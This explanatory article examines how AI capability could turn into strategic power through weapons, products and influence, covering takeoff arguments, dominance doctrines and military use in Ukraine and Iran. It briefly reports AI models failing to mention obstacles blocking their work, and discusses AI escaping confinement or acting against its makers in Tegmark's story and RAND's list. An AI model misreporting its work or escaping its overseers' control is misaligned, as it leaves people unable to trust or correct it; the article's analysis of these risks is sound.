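# How AI that solves real-world problems could become strategic power: weapons, products and influence operations

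## What strategic advantage means

Strategic advantage from artificial intelligence (AI) is the edge over rivals that a government, company or other organised group could gain by using highly capable AI systems to solve practical problems. Such a group might design better weapons, sell products that other people come to depend on, or change what large numbers of people believe. Specialists disagree about how big the edge could get and how long it could last. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI that draws on interviews with national security leaders, describes possibilities ranging from gradual improvement, with benefits arriving over time as with other technologies, to a jump in capability where a small lead gives one country a decisive advantage over the rest.

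### Capability and power

Capability is what an AI system can do when asked, as measured on tasks. Power is the ability of a state, a company or a smaller group to get outcomes it wants when others resist. It is easy to mistake capability for power, and a mathematical result from November 2026 shows how much the two can differ.

The Riemann Hypothesis, posed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, concerns the pattern of the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes a note in which he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument.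 A day later the volunteers and organisations around Lean certified it as correct. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that they did so because dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem was the right one, and several separate checking programs had accepted the proof.

As evidence of capability this is about as good as one result can be, though Alpöge steered the work towards a promising approach. It brought very little power. The hypothesis has no immediate practical applications, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, so no government has to change a policy because of it. Even the prize money is not automatic. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution, but its rules require publication, general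 acceptance and a wait of at least two years, and its president has said that it has not decided whether to pay for a proof that relied so heavily on AI, as International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. If the institute refuses, the theorem gives Anthropic no way to make it pay. (The proof may have helped the company indirectly. It appeared in the week Anthropic's shares began trading, and investors' money buys other things.)

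Suppose the same skill in number theory had produced a fast way to break a foreign ministry's encryption. A state with that method could read the ministry's instructions to its negotiators and extract terms they had meant to refuse. The mathematics need not be any deeper to give the state this power. A laboratory whose model proves theorems has power only if the results can force someone who resists to yield, as the negotiators would here.

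### Strategic and decisive advantage

A strategic advantage is an edge large enough to change what rivals can do or dare to do. The broken cipher is an example. A ministry that learns of the break has to stop sending sensitive messages until it has a replacement, and a ministry that only suspects one may do the same. Jim Mitre of RAND, a US policy research organisation, similarly told a Senate subcommittee that beliefs about whether general AI is feasible, and whether developing it first brings an advantage, could matter as much as the technology (Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*).

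The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for an edge sufficient for complete world domination. Reading another country's diplomatic traffic falls far short of that, because the victim still has an army, an economy and allies, and can change its ciphers. RAND researchers use a separate term, "decisive economic advantage", for competition in which feedback keeps widening the leader's economic lead.

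How long an advantage lasts depends partly on diffusion, the spread of a technology to others by copying, trade, theft or independent discovery. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret, but the method appeared in the open literature years later. Pruet and colleagues use this case to argue that a good enough AI system could work out a rival's technological secret from physics or mathematics alone. Capable AI could therefore help one actor pull ahead and also help others catch up.

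### The three channels

A channel is a route by which AI capability becomes power. Three matter most.

Weapons can take away a country's ability to resist. A country that has lost its air defences may still want to refuse a demand, but it can no longer defend that refusal. Products bring in money, which can buy almost every other instrument of power. They can also create dependence, and a customer who cannot do without a supplier is under pressure to accept the supplier's terms. Influence operations are organised and usually covert campaigns to change what a population believes or does. They work on beliefs, so the target of a successful operation may never try to resist.

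In practice the channels overlap. Pruet and colleagues argue that general-purpose technology and long-run economic shifts have often changed the balance of power more than any particular weapon. Their best example is the marine chronometer, which was meant to help merchant ships find their longitude but also let European navies reach countries they couldn't reach before. In another of their cases, the Haber-Bosch process reduced Germany's need for natural saltpetre in explosives, which weakened the leverage of saltpetre sellers. One of their interviewees, Pat Fitch of Los Alamos National Laboratory, worried less about weapons than about a competitor quietly using AI to put fusion power on the grid or build a $500 electric car.

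Pruet and colleagues divide the subject differently, into force, resources and the ability to understand the competitive environment. Understanding a rival better is valuable, but an actor still has to act on that understanding, so it helps mainly by making the three channels more effective. Pruet and colleagues treat AI's effects on human perception and trust as outside their scope, so the paper is little help on influence operations.

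### Conversion

Conversion is the step from capability to power, and it is really a sequence of steps. Take a denser battery for military drones, an advance that Pruet and colleagues list among those that could disturb deterrence:

1. Solve the problem. An AI model proposes a material that ought to store more energy.
2. Test the answer. A laboratory makes the material and finds out whether it survives heat, impact and repeated charging.
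3. Produce it. A factory turns out the battery in quantity, at a price that somebody will pay.
4. Adopt it. An army buys the drones, trains crews and rewrites its plans around them.
5. Use it against resistance. The drones fly against an opponent who jams them, shoots them down or has built some too.

A failure at any step stops the sequence. If each of the five steps has an 80% chance of success, given success at the ones before, the whole sequence succeeds only about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). These numbers are only illustrative. But an actor with plenty of AI can attempt a hundred projects at once, and if each has a 5% chance of success, it should still expect about five to succeed.

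Many specialists think most attempts stall at adoption. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a person with a feast in front of him and his jaw wired shut. Mitre says that in the history of military innovation, the ability to adopt a technology has mattered more than being first to the breakthrough. Factories had a similar problem with electricity, which they at first used only to replace their central source of mechanical power. This history is decent evidence about technologies that people had to learn to use, but weaker evidence about one that might take over some of the learning.

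A small example from November 2026 shows how AI and people currently divide the work. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic says that its new model designed three working electronic devices from scratch. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* identifies them as a voice-assistant hub, a speakerphone and a handheld virtual pet, and reports that another firm, Diode, supported the manufacturing. The model did the design, but manufacturing still required people with equipment. A working virtual pet is also much less demanding to make than a product that people depend on.

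Software is different because testing can take minutes and another copy costs almost nothing. This is one reason cyberattack comes up first in most discussions of AI-made weapons.

### Why general AI differs from a single invention

Mitre describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI with human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Three properties would set it apart from an invention with one use, such as a better battery, and current systems already have each of them to some degree.

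One AI system can work on many kinds of problems. Anthropic says that the model behind the three gadgets also solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and helped its engineers with software migrations that had been infeasible. Pruet and colleagues observe that frontier models have tended to improve in mathematics, coding and writing together. If that pattern holds, the group that reaches one important threshold first will probably reach many others first. But it might not hold, and Pruet and colleagues also consider "spiky" AI, which has extraordinary ability in a few narrow areas. A leader in spiky AI could be far ahead in cyberattack and ordinary at everything else.

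The system can also be copied. A country that wants a thousand more first-rate engineers has to wait for universities to train them, but a company that wants a thousand more instances of a model needs chips and electricity. Business Today reports that Anthropic used more than 1,000 AI agents (instances of a model that carry out tasks with some independence) to build a prototype operating system in eight days. If all of them ran the whole time, one agent would have needed about 22 years. The prototype is experimental and the account is the company's own, but it makes Mitre's thought experiment less far-fetched than it was in March 2025, when he asked what the US government would do if a company announced that it could produce, on demand, the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans.

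Hardware limits how many copies of a model can run. Pruet and colleagues roughly estimate that the United States has more than five million specialised AI chips, and they propose that governments track how much model output a country can produce at a given quality. The ease of copying is also a risk to the owner, because a thief who takes the model's files has the whole model.

The third property is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Unlike a new battery, a better model might help its developers find the next one faster, so a lead could build on itself. Whether that happens depends on how much each model accelerates research and how much harder each further improvement gets. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human capabilities,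 according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. OpenAI describes a more modest effect so far. It rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement, the first model with that rating that it has released to the public, and says the rating is equivalent to giving every researcher a very capable assistant engineer (Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó dos modelos nuevos para ChatGPT* (2026)).

### What systems can do in late 2026, and who controls them

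A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, so the list changes quickly. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) counts new flagships from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within ten days in November, with one from the Chinese company Alibaba in between. All of them are closed, meaning that customers send requests to the company's servers and never get a copy of the model. The company can therefore refuse a customer, raise the price or keep the best version for itself. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and the developer cannot take them back.

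Developers already use that control. Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which is available to everyone, and as Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is for organisations it has vetted. Alpöge found his proof with an internal version of Claude, so developers may have more capable models than the public ones.

OpenAI places both of its November releases at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity on its own risk scale, because they find and exploit software flaws more effectively than earlier models. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 correctly predicted the structures of 28 out of 34 virus protein shells. These are the companies' own ratings and tests, whereas outsiders checked the Riemann proof within a day. But in two of OpenAI's tests the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle blocking their work, such as a missing file, and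 an organisation that wants to rely on them has to allow for that.

None of this shows how much power the systems confer. In February 2026 Pruet and colleagues judged that AI was not yet changing the foundations of any nation's power. They could not say whether this was because the models were too weak or because users had not found the right methods. The models have improved since then, but the most impressive result of November was a theorem, which did not force anyone to yield.

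Private companies hold most of this capability. Mitre says one of the US government's difficulties is that it is not developing the technology itself, and Pruet and colleagues think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country. Some researchers worry about what will happen if companies reach superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reports that a few firms would then have enormous power.

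### RAND's five problems

Mitre and his RAND colleague Joel Predd published one widely used map of these concerns in February 2025. It lists five problems that AGI would pose for national security, which Mitre set out for the Senate a month later:

1. Wonder weapons: AGI might suddenly give its first owner a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that leaves the victim unable to reply in kind.
2. Systemic shifts: wide adoption might change what wins military competitions, for example by favouring those who hide over those who search, or large numbers over precision.
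3. Empowered nonexperts: a model might explain to people without training how to make dangerous weapons. Knowing how to build one is not the same as building it, Mitre notes, but other technologies are making the building easier.
4. Artificial entities: an AI system might act with enough autonomy to become an actor in its own right, perhaps against its makers' intentions.
5. Instability: the race for AGI might itself bring on a conflict, through fear or misjudgement of what a rival is about to gain.

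The first two problems concern the advantage an actor could win, and the fifth concerns how others would react to the prospect. The third is the most dangerous form of diffusion. The fourth drops the assumption, common to all the definitions above, that a person or an organisation is in charge of the AI. The list has no separate entries for commercial products or mass persuasion, so it leaves out much of those two channels, which is unsurprising in a list for defence planners.

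Mitre has stressed that progress on one of these problems could unintentionally make another worse, according to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). For instance, restricting the strongest models to a few vetted users would keep dangerous instructions away from nonexperts, but it would also concentrate the capability in fewer hands. A rival who cannot see what those users are doing with it would have more reason to fear a wonder weapon.

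## The argument from a lead in AI to lasting dominance

Fear of a wonder weapon makes sense only if a lead in AI could become an advantage that nobody else can undo. The argument that it could has five premises:

1. Some actor gains a large lead in AI.
2. That actor can convert the lead into power.
3. The conversion finishes before others catch up.
4. Rivals do not stop it.
5. The holder uses the advantage and can keep it.

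The conclusion depends on all five, but they are not independent. A big enough lead would speed up conversion and make resistance harder, so much of the disagreement is about how big a lead can get and how long it can last.

Writers on the subject often combine several of the premises. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs the case for a national race to AGI in order to oppose it. There, premises 2 to 4 are covered by the single assumption that an actor gains a decisive strategic advantage by controlling AGI while its competitors do not.

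### Bostrom's version

Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He started from the speed of the takeoff, his term for the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before any other begins. If it lasts decades, many projects will go through it at the same time, possibly without any of them getting far ahead. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord expect the same of a slow takeoff, and add that developers would probably license copies of their systems for commercial reasons and competitors would have time to improve their alternatives.

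In Bostrom's example of a case in between, the takeoff takes a year and one project enters it six months before its nearest competitor. Each project's AI needs nine months before it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and another three to become strongly superintelligent. When the leader's AI becomes strongly superintelligent, the competitor is six months into its own takeoff, and its AI is still three months short of the first threshold. The six-month lead would be decisive even though the two takeoffs overlapped.

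A six-month lead is within the range Bostrom found in six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union. The runner-up was about 49 months behind with the fission bomb, 36 with the fusion bomb and 60 with missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads. The gap was four months for both satellites and intercontinental missiles, and one month for human spaceflight. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Katja Grace sums up the range as a few months to a few years. All six technologies needed heavy industry, so they are a weak guide to AI, which a thief could carry away on a drive. Bostrom thought mathematical discoveries might be a closer comparison.

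To explain how AI capability could be converted into power, he listed six "cognitive superpowers": intelligence amplification (making itself smarter), strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. The list covers all three channels, since hacking and technology research yield weapons, economic productivity yields products to sell, and influence operations need social manipulation. An AI that was good enough at intelligence amplification could use it to acquire the other five.

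However, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a post from the same reading group as Grace's, he counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. That makes premise 2 close to true by definition, since an AI that outdoes the whole world at hacking would give its owner power. It is still unclear whether any AI will get that far ahead while everyone else's AI stays behind.

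The same post quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom had argued that a small increase in brain size had spectacular results in humans. Davis replied that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect. He suggested that a supercomputer might be to a person what an elephant is to a mouse, more intelligent but not correspondingly more powerful.

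Premise 5 (the holder uses the advantage) failed its one good historical test. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949. Prominent intellectuals, among them Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, advocated threatening or launching a first strike while the monopoly lasted, but the government did neither. Part of Bostrom's explanation is that conquest by nuclear war would have killed an almost unthinkable number of people. He expected a larger technological lead to reduce the number of deaths. A state that could disarm every other state without killing anyone would find conquest much more tempting. He also noted that human conspirators face the risk that a smaller clique among them will turn on the rest, whereas a single AI system does not.

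### The dominance doctrine

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to the United States and China in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". According to the *Summary of Situational Awareness* on the Effective Altruism Forum, he expected AGI by about 2027, which would accelerate AI research so much that vastly superhuman AI would follow about a year later.

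*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him saying that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, since months might separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. He imagined billions of drones, and robot factories that make thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile.

Amadori and colleagues call this view the dominance doctrine and break it into three steps. First, automated research makes a lead in AI insurmountable. Second, the leader's AI supplies weapons and defences that amount to a decisive strategic advantage. Third, the leader uses that advantage, or the threat of it, to neutralise its opponents and stop their AI programmes. The first step covers premises 1 and 3. Premise 4 drops out almost unnoticed, because rivals can no longer act by the time they would want to.

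The survey contrasts the dominance doctrine with a replacement doctrine, in which AI takes over much human work without overturning the balance of power, and an extinction doctrine, in which humans lose control of superintelligence. Believers in dominance and believers in extinction largely agree about how fast AI will progress, but disagree about whether the people who build a superintelligence will be able to control it. The five premises rest on the assumption that they will. If that assumption is wrong, the AI could become dominant instead of its owner.

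### Tegmark's story

The physicist Max Tegmark opened his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story in which all five premises hold. The Omegas, a small team inside a technology company, secretly build an AI called Prometheus and confine it for fear that it will escape.

| What happens | Premises | What has to be true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prometheus is good at designing AI, and it redesigns itself again and again. | 1 | AI research speeds up sharply, and no other team has anything similar. |
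| It does small paid jobs on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for such work. | 2, 4 | Nobody finds out who is really doing the jobs. |
| The Omegas set up a media company and sell the films that Prometheus makes. | 2, 3 | Audiences pay, and no other studio has an equally good AI. |
| Front companies sell new technology that Prometheus has designed. | 2, 3 | People and factories can turn the designs into goods before competitors match them. |
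| The Omegas' news outlets win the public's trust and then shift its opinions. | 2, 4 | Governments and rival media cannot undo the effect. |
| Politicians with the Omegas' backing win office, and a global alliance takes over from national governments. | 4, 5 | States give up power without a fight, and the Omegas stay united and in control of Prometheus. |

The Omegas achieve lasting dominance through products and influence, without a weapon. Several of the steps look less far-fetched now than they did in 2017. The argument depends most on the assumption in the first row, that no second team has a comparable AI. The Omegas' early income comes from charging what human workers charge while paying only for computing. If another team offered the same service a few months later, prices would fall towards the cost of computing, and customers would get most of the gain. Making films, building factories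 and winning elections take months or years, so an imitator would have plenty of time to catch up.

### How far ahead the leader is

In practice, imitators catch up quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If the estimate is right, anyone with enough chips can run an open model roughly as good as a frontier model, at least on tests, about four months after the frontier model appears.

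The true lead could be longer if developers are keeping better models to themselves. It could also be longer on work that the tests cover badly.

The closed developers seem to be even closer to one another. In November, rival companies released several flagship models in under a fortnight, each giving customers who wanted the best model a reason to reconsider their choice. Releases this close together make it hard to believe that one company is far ahead, although release dates alone can't show who leads or by how much.

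Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025/26 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Most of those cycles have yet to happen, so the prediction could still come true, but at the end of 2026 there is no sign of it in the public models.

The picture is similar between countries, but the evidence is older. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), relying on Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months, and concludes that advantages in AI disappear in months. That may be right, but a gap in test scores doesn't show how long a follower would need to catch up. Closing the last two percent could take a week or a year, depending on how hard the remaining questions are.

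Task length is a more useful way to convert between time and capability. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. Amadori and colleagues cite METR's early-2025 estimate that this length doubles every seven months. Progress has since looked faster. In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of about four months, using a stricter version of the measure.

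If the length of the tasks that AI models can manage doubles every four months, a model with a lead of L months can manage tasks 2^(L/4) times as long as the follower's model can. A four-month lead gives a factor of 2, and a twelve-month lead gives a factor of 8. With a twelve-month lead, the leader's model can manage a task that takes a person a full working day when the follower's can manage one that takes an hour. With the older doubling time of seven months, the factors would be about 1.5 and 3.3.

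Neither the 2 nor the 8 measures power. Suppose that breaking into a certain military network is a forty-hour task. If the leader's model can handle eight-hour tasks and the follower's can handle four-hour tasks, both fail, and the factor of 2 gives the leader no advantage here. Some months later, the leader's model can handle forty-hour tasks and the follower's can handle twenty-hour tasks. The factor is still 2, but now only the leader gets in, unless the follower's engineers have disconnected the network in the meantime. The measure also leaves out how many copies each side can run, how often the model fails, and everything that has to happen after the model produces an answer.

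### Copying and theft

Followers catch up partly through their own research and partly by drawing on the leader's work. In a method called distillation, a competitor sends a leading model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This transfers some of the leading model's skill without access to its parameters, but it works only if the competitor can query the model.

A developer can make distillation harder by closing suspicious accounts. It can prevent distillation altogether by keeping the model secret, but then it gives up the income from selling access. The Omegas avoid this trade-off by selling what Prometheus makes instead of access to it.

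Selling access also spreads the advantage among the buyers. Grace points out that all the copies of an AI could together be more capable than the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, because different parties would control different copies. If a company rents the same model to two rival armies, the balance between them changes very little.

Stealing a model's parameters is quicker than distilling the model and copies it more completely. According to the *Summary of Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner thought American safety efforts would be mostly irrelevant if others stole an AGI's parameters. Even so, a thief would not gain the whole lead, because it would need chips to run the model at scale and would fall behind again unless it could improve the model or keep stealing.

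### Whether a short lead could be enough

A lead of a few months might still be enough for lasting dominance if progress were fast. Daniel Kokotajlo argued this in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He adopted AI researcher Paul Christiano's forecast that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.

Kokotajlo argued that several times during the industrial era, one great power could have conquered the world as it was thirty years earlier. He used Elo ratings, the chess system in which a 400-point edge means winning about 90% of the time, and guessed that the Germany of 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, the lead needed for the same superiority shrinks from thirty years to between 3 and 0.3 years. The lower figure, just under four months, is close to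 Epoch's lag for open-weight models, but it applies only if progress is 100 times faster. Overall, he put the chance that one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a future at 30% or more.

Kokotajlo used a simple model to argue that a project can get ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. In the model, each project discovers ideas and decides whether to publish or hoard them. Every project can use all the published ideas plus its own hoard, so the one with the biggest hoard has access to the most ideas, even though the others together discover more. He also expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research. The Soviet Union made its first bomb four years after the United States, despite having spies inside the Manhattan Project.

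The comparison with Soviet atomic spying looks weak for AI because a stolen model is already the finished product. Soviet agents could pass on knowledge of how to make a bomb, but the country still had to produce the material and build the weapon.

Kokotajlo later found a deeper problem with his hoarding argument. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has hoarded as many ideas as the world produces in a year. If research everywhere then speeds up tenfold, the world can produce that many in about five weeks. The lead needed for dominance also shrinks tenfold, from thirty years to three, so the leader is exactly as far from dominance as before. To get closer, it has to add to its hoard faster than the world adds to the public stock of ideas. That is very hard for a project that makes 10% of its own discoveries and takes the other 90% from the public. Kokotajlo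 withdrew the argument, but he still guessed that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get far enough ahead.

Christiano put the difficulty in terms of money in a 2014 contribution to Grace's post. He wrote that new technologies usually spread throughout the world, or in wartime stay within one country or coalition. A team with a budget of $1 billion would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. The objection is somewhat weaker now that budgets have grown, because a company that spends $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold jump to reach the same total. Christiano also allowed that AI research capacity could quickly go from a small part of the world's resources to the most important one, in which case a company that had seemed tiny could suddenly hold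 most of what matters.

### Recursive self-improvement

The leader Kokotajlo describes cannot pull far ahead because most of its ideas come from outside. That would change if AI did the research, because a developer could then keep its best researchers to itself by not releasing its best model. Recursive self-improvement therefore matters more to premise 1 (a large lead) than any measurement of how far rivals lag today.

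Bostrom wrote the relationship as an equation:

dI/dt = O / R

Here, I is the system's intelligence, O is "optimisation power" (the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system) and R is "recalcitrance" (how strongly the system resists improvement). The outcome depends heavily on R, as two cases show.

Suppose first that the AI does all the work on itself, so that O equals I, and that recalcitrance stays at a constant k. Then dI/dt = I/k, which gives exponential growth, I = Ae^(t/k). A second project on the same curve, T months behind, always has the same fraction of the leader's level, e^(−T/k). The absolute difference between them grows without limit, but the ratio and the lead in time stay constant. According to Amadori and colleagues, believers in dominance expect that any gap could only grow under "exponentially compounding progress". With plain exponential growth, this is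 true of the absolute difference but not of the ratio or the lead in time.

Recalcitrance could also fall as the system gets smarter. In Bostrom's example, human effort at first doubles the AI's capability every 18 months. Eventually the AI contributes as much as the humans do. From that point, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months. This growth is superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the last.

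On this curve, if an identical project is four months behind, the leader is only about 17% more capable when the leader's AI first matches the human contribution. By the time the leader has improved a thousandfold, the follower has improved about sixfold from the same starting point, so the leader is about 170 times more capable, although its lead is still four months. Bostrom offered these curves only as illustrations and said that the real shape of recalcitrance was not yet well characterised. A real system would also run into physical limits before the curve went vertical.

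The evidence from 2026 fits a modest version of the argument. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as a capable assistant, which implies faster research with people still in charge of it. The doubling time for task length has shortened, which could be because AI is speeding up its own development or because companies bought more chips and hired more people. The trend alone is not enough to tell which.

If self-improvement were already powerful inside one company, its competitors' products should be falling behind, and they don't seem to be. This is only weak evidence against a strong version of the argument, because all the leading companies may be speeding up together. Grace observed in 2014 that until an AI does most of the work of improving itself, most of its improvement comes from the rest of the world, which is therefore probably improving about as fast.

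A shortage of chips for experiments may be a bigger obstacle. A thousand extra AI researchers who share the same chips will spend much of their time waiting to test their ideas. According to Amadori and colleagues, believers in the dominance doctrine expect AI to relieve such shortages by designing faster chips and speeding up their production. But building a chip factory is a large physical project, so a self-improving AI would have to go through some of the same slow steps of conversion as any other invention.

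### Whether conversion finishes in time

Premise 3 depends on how long conversion takes compared with the lead. A software exploit might go from discovery to use in days, well within a four-month lead. A new missile interceptor needs testing, factories and trained crews. If that takes two years, competitors will have had equally good AI for twenty months by the time the first interceptor is ready.

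The leader may still get the interceptor first. If a competitor starts work four months later and builds at the same speed, the leader will be the only one with it for four months, though the competitor might notice the factories and try pre-emption or sabotage. Those four months would be useful in a crisis, but the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for about twelve times as long and did not gain lasting dominance from it. To do better, a short AI lead would have to produce either a much more usable weapon or much faster factories, and Aschenbrenner's scenario includes both.

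Even a finished weapon has to work against an opponent who also has AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner of a race to AGI could completely dominate the losers. A slightly weaker AI may be good enough for defence, depending on what the defender has to protect. A country that only needs to make an invader's losses unacceptable can do so with somewhat worse drones and planning. Computer networks are harder to defend with a weaker AI. If the attacker's AI finds a thousand flaws and the defender's AI finds and repairs 900 of them first, the attacker still has a hundred ways in.

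But a follower that starts only slightly weaker may fall further behind once AI does the research, until its defences are useless. On Bostrom's curve with falling recalcitrance (the difficulty of making an AI more capable), a follower that began four months behind would face an AI about 170 times as capable within a year and a half. With constant recalcitrance, it would stay four months behind indefinitely, and its defences would only have to hold against an attacker four months ahead.

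## AI in armies today

Armies already use AI in combat, so there is some direct evidence of its military value. Most of this evidence comes from Ukraine, where small drones carry AI, and from the American bombing of Iran in 2026. In both wars AI has saved a great deal of human work, but it is much less clear that it has achieved anyone's political goals.

### Recognising targets

Image recognition is the oldest of these uses. Engineers train a model on labelled pictures until it can mark a truck or a missile launcher in footage it has never seen, which saves analysts from having to watch for them. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, reports that American drones in Iraq and Afghanistan filmed far more footage than analysts could watch, and that some of it was never seen. In 2022 the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one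 analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images.

People still have to check what the model marks, because a model can be 99% accurate and still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose a model scans 100,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. It finds 99 of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of the other vehicles. That makes 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about one alarm in eleven is right. A picture may also be out of date, or show a building without showing what people use it for.

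### Drones in Ukraine

After a visit to Ukraine, Scharre reported in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* that human pilots still flew most of the drones there by remote control in 2024. A pilot needs a radio link to the drone, so a jammer that blocks the link can make the drone useless.

One remedy for jamming is to put a small AI model on the drone. The operator flies the drone to the area and picks a target, and the software steers the final approach even if the link fails. The defence analyst John Arquilla, in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (2026), describes Ukrainian forces doing this routinely. The operator still has to get the drone close enough to identify a target before the jamming starts, and the software can lose a target behind smoke or trees.

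The same software also reduces the number of operators needed. Ukraine has thousands more drones than trained operators, so one operator now often guides several drones towards the battle and leaves the last phase of each attack to the AI. These drones are still some way from being a swarm, which would divide the targets among its members. Arquilla calls swarming a fairly straightforward matter of programming, but that seems optimistic for combat, because drones usually have to communicate to coordinate, and an enemy can jam those links too.

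Arquilla credits AI drones with helping to hold Russia's larger army to a slower daily advance than the British managed on the Somme in 1916. He gives no hit rates, and mines, artillery and drones under full human control also slowed the Russians, so the comparison doesn't show how much the AI contributed.

### Maven and the planning of strikes

The Maven Smart System is the main American program for combining intelligence and proposing targets. The data company Palantir builds the system, which grew out of Project Maven, founded by the Pentagon in 2017. Maven puts drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals on one map. According to CSIS, an operator can select a target that the AI has marked, compare the time, distance and fuel for each weapon that could reach it, order the strike and watch the result.

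This mostly saves clerical work. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said analysts once spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army targeting team of about 20 people used Maven to match the performance of a team of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. The comparison may overstate how much Maven reduces the staff needed in a war, because opponents in exercises rarely work as hard at hiding as a real enemy does.

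Planning a strike takes more than finding a target. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, sets out the steps at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East:

1. Intelligence staff keep a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites.
2. A specialist matches a munition to each target, such as a bunker-buster for a buried facility.
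3. Strategy staff assemble the choices into a war plan.
4. Operations staff break the plan down into orders for aircraft, typically two days ahead.

Maven speeds up all four steps. Since late 2024 it has also included a large language model, Anthropic's Claude, although the Pentagon and Anthropic have since fallen out over how the military may use it. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can ask for a list of radar stations or missile batteries in order of importance, and that after an attack the system can read the damage reports and draw up a new list within minutes. The list will repeat any mistake in the database, and faster planning doesn't increase the supply of bombs. Maven also doesn't determine which losses, if any, would make the enemy give in.

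### Venezuela and the pace of the Iran campaign

American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in early 2026. According to press reports cited by CSIS, they used Claude in the operation through an unspecified Palantir system. CSIS does not say what Claude contributed, so the raid's success is poor evidence of AI's military value.

There is much more evidence about the use of AI in Iran, which the United States and Israel began bombing on 28 February 2026 in a campaign the Americans call Operation Epic Fury. American officials have spoken about AI mostly in general terms. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools reduce processes that took hours or days to seconds, and that humans will always make the final decision to shoot. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) notes that he did not name the tools. His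 spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, said in a Bloomberg story republished by Jewish World Review that AI initially screens data so that analysts can concentrate on verification.

Anonymous sources told the Washington Post that Maven and Claude suggested hundreds of targets, supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven performed in the Iran war.

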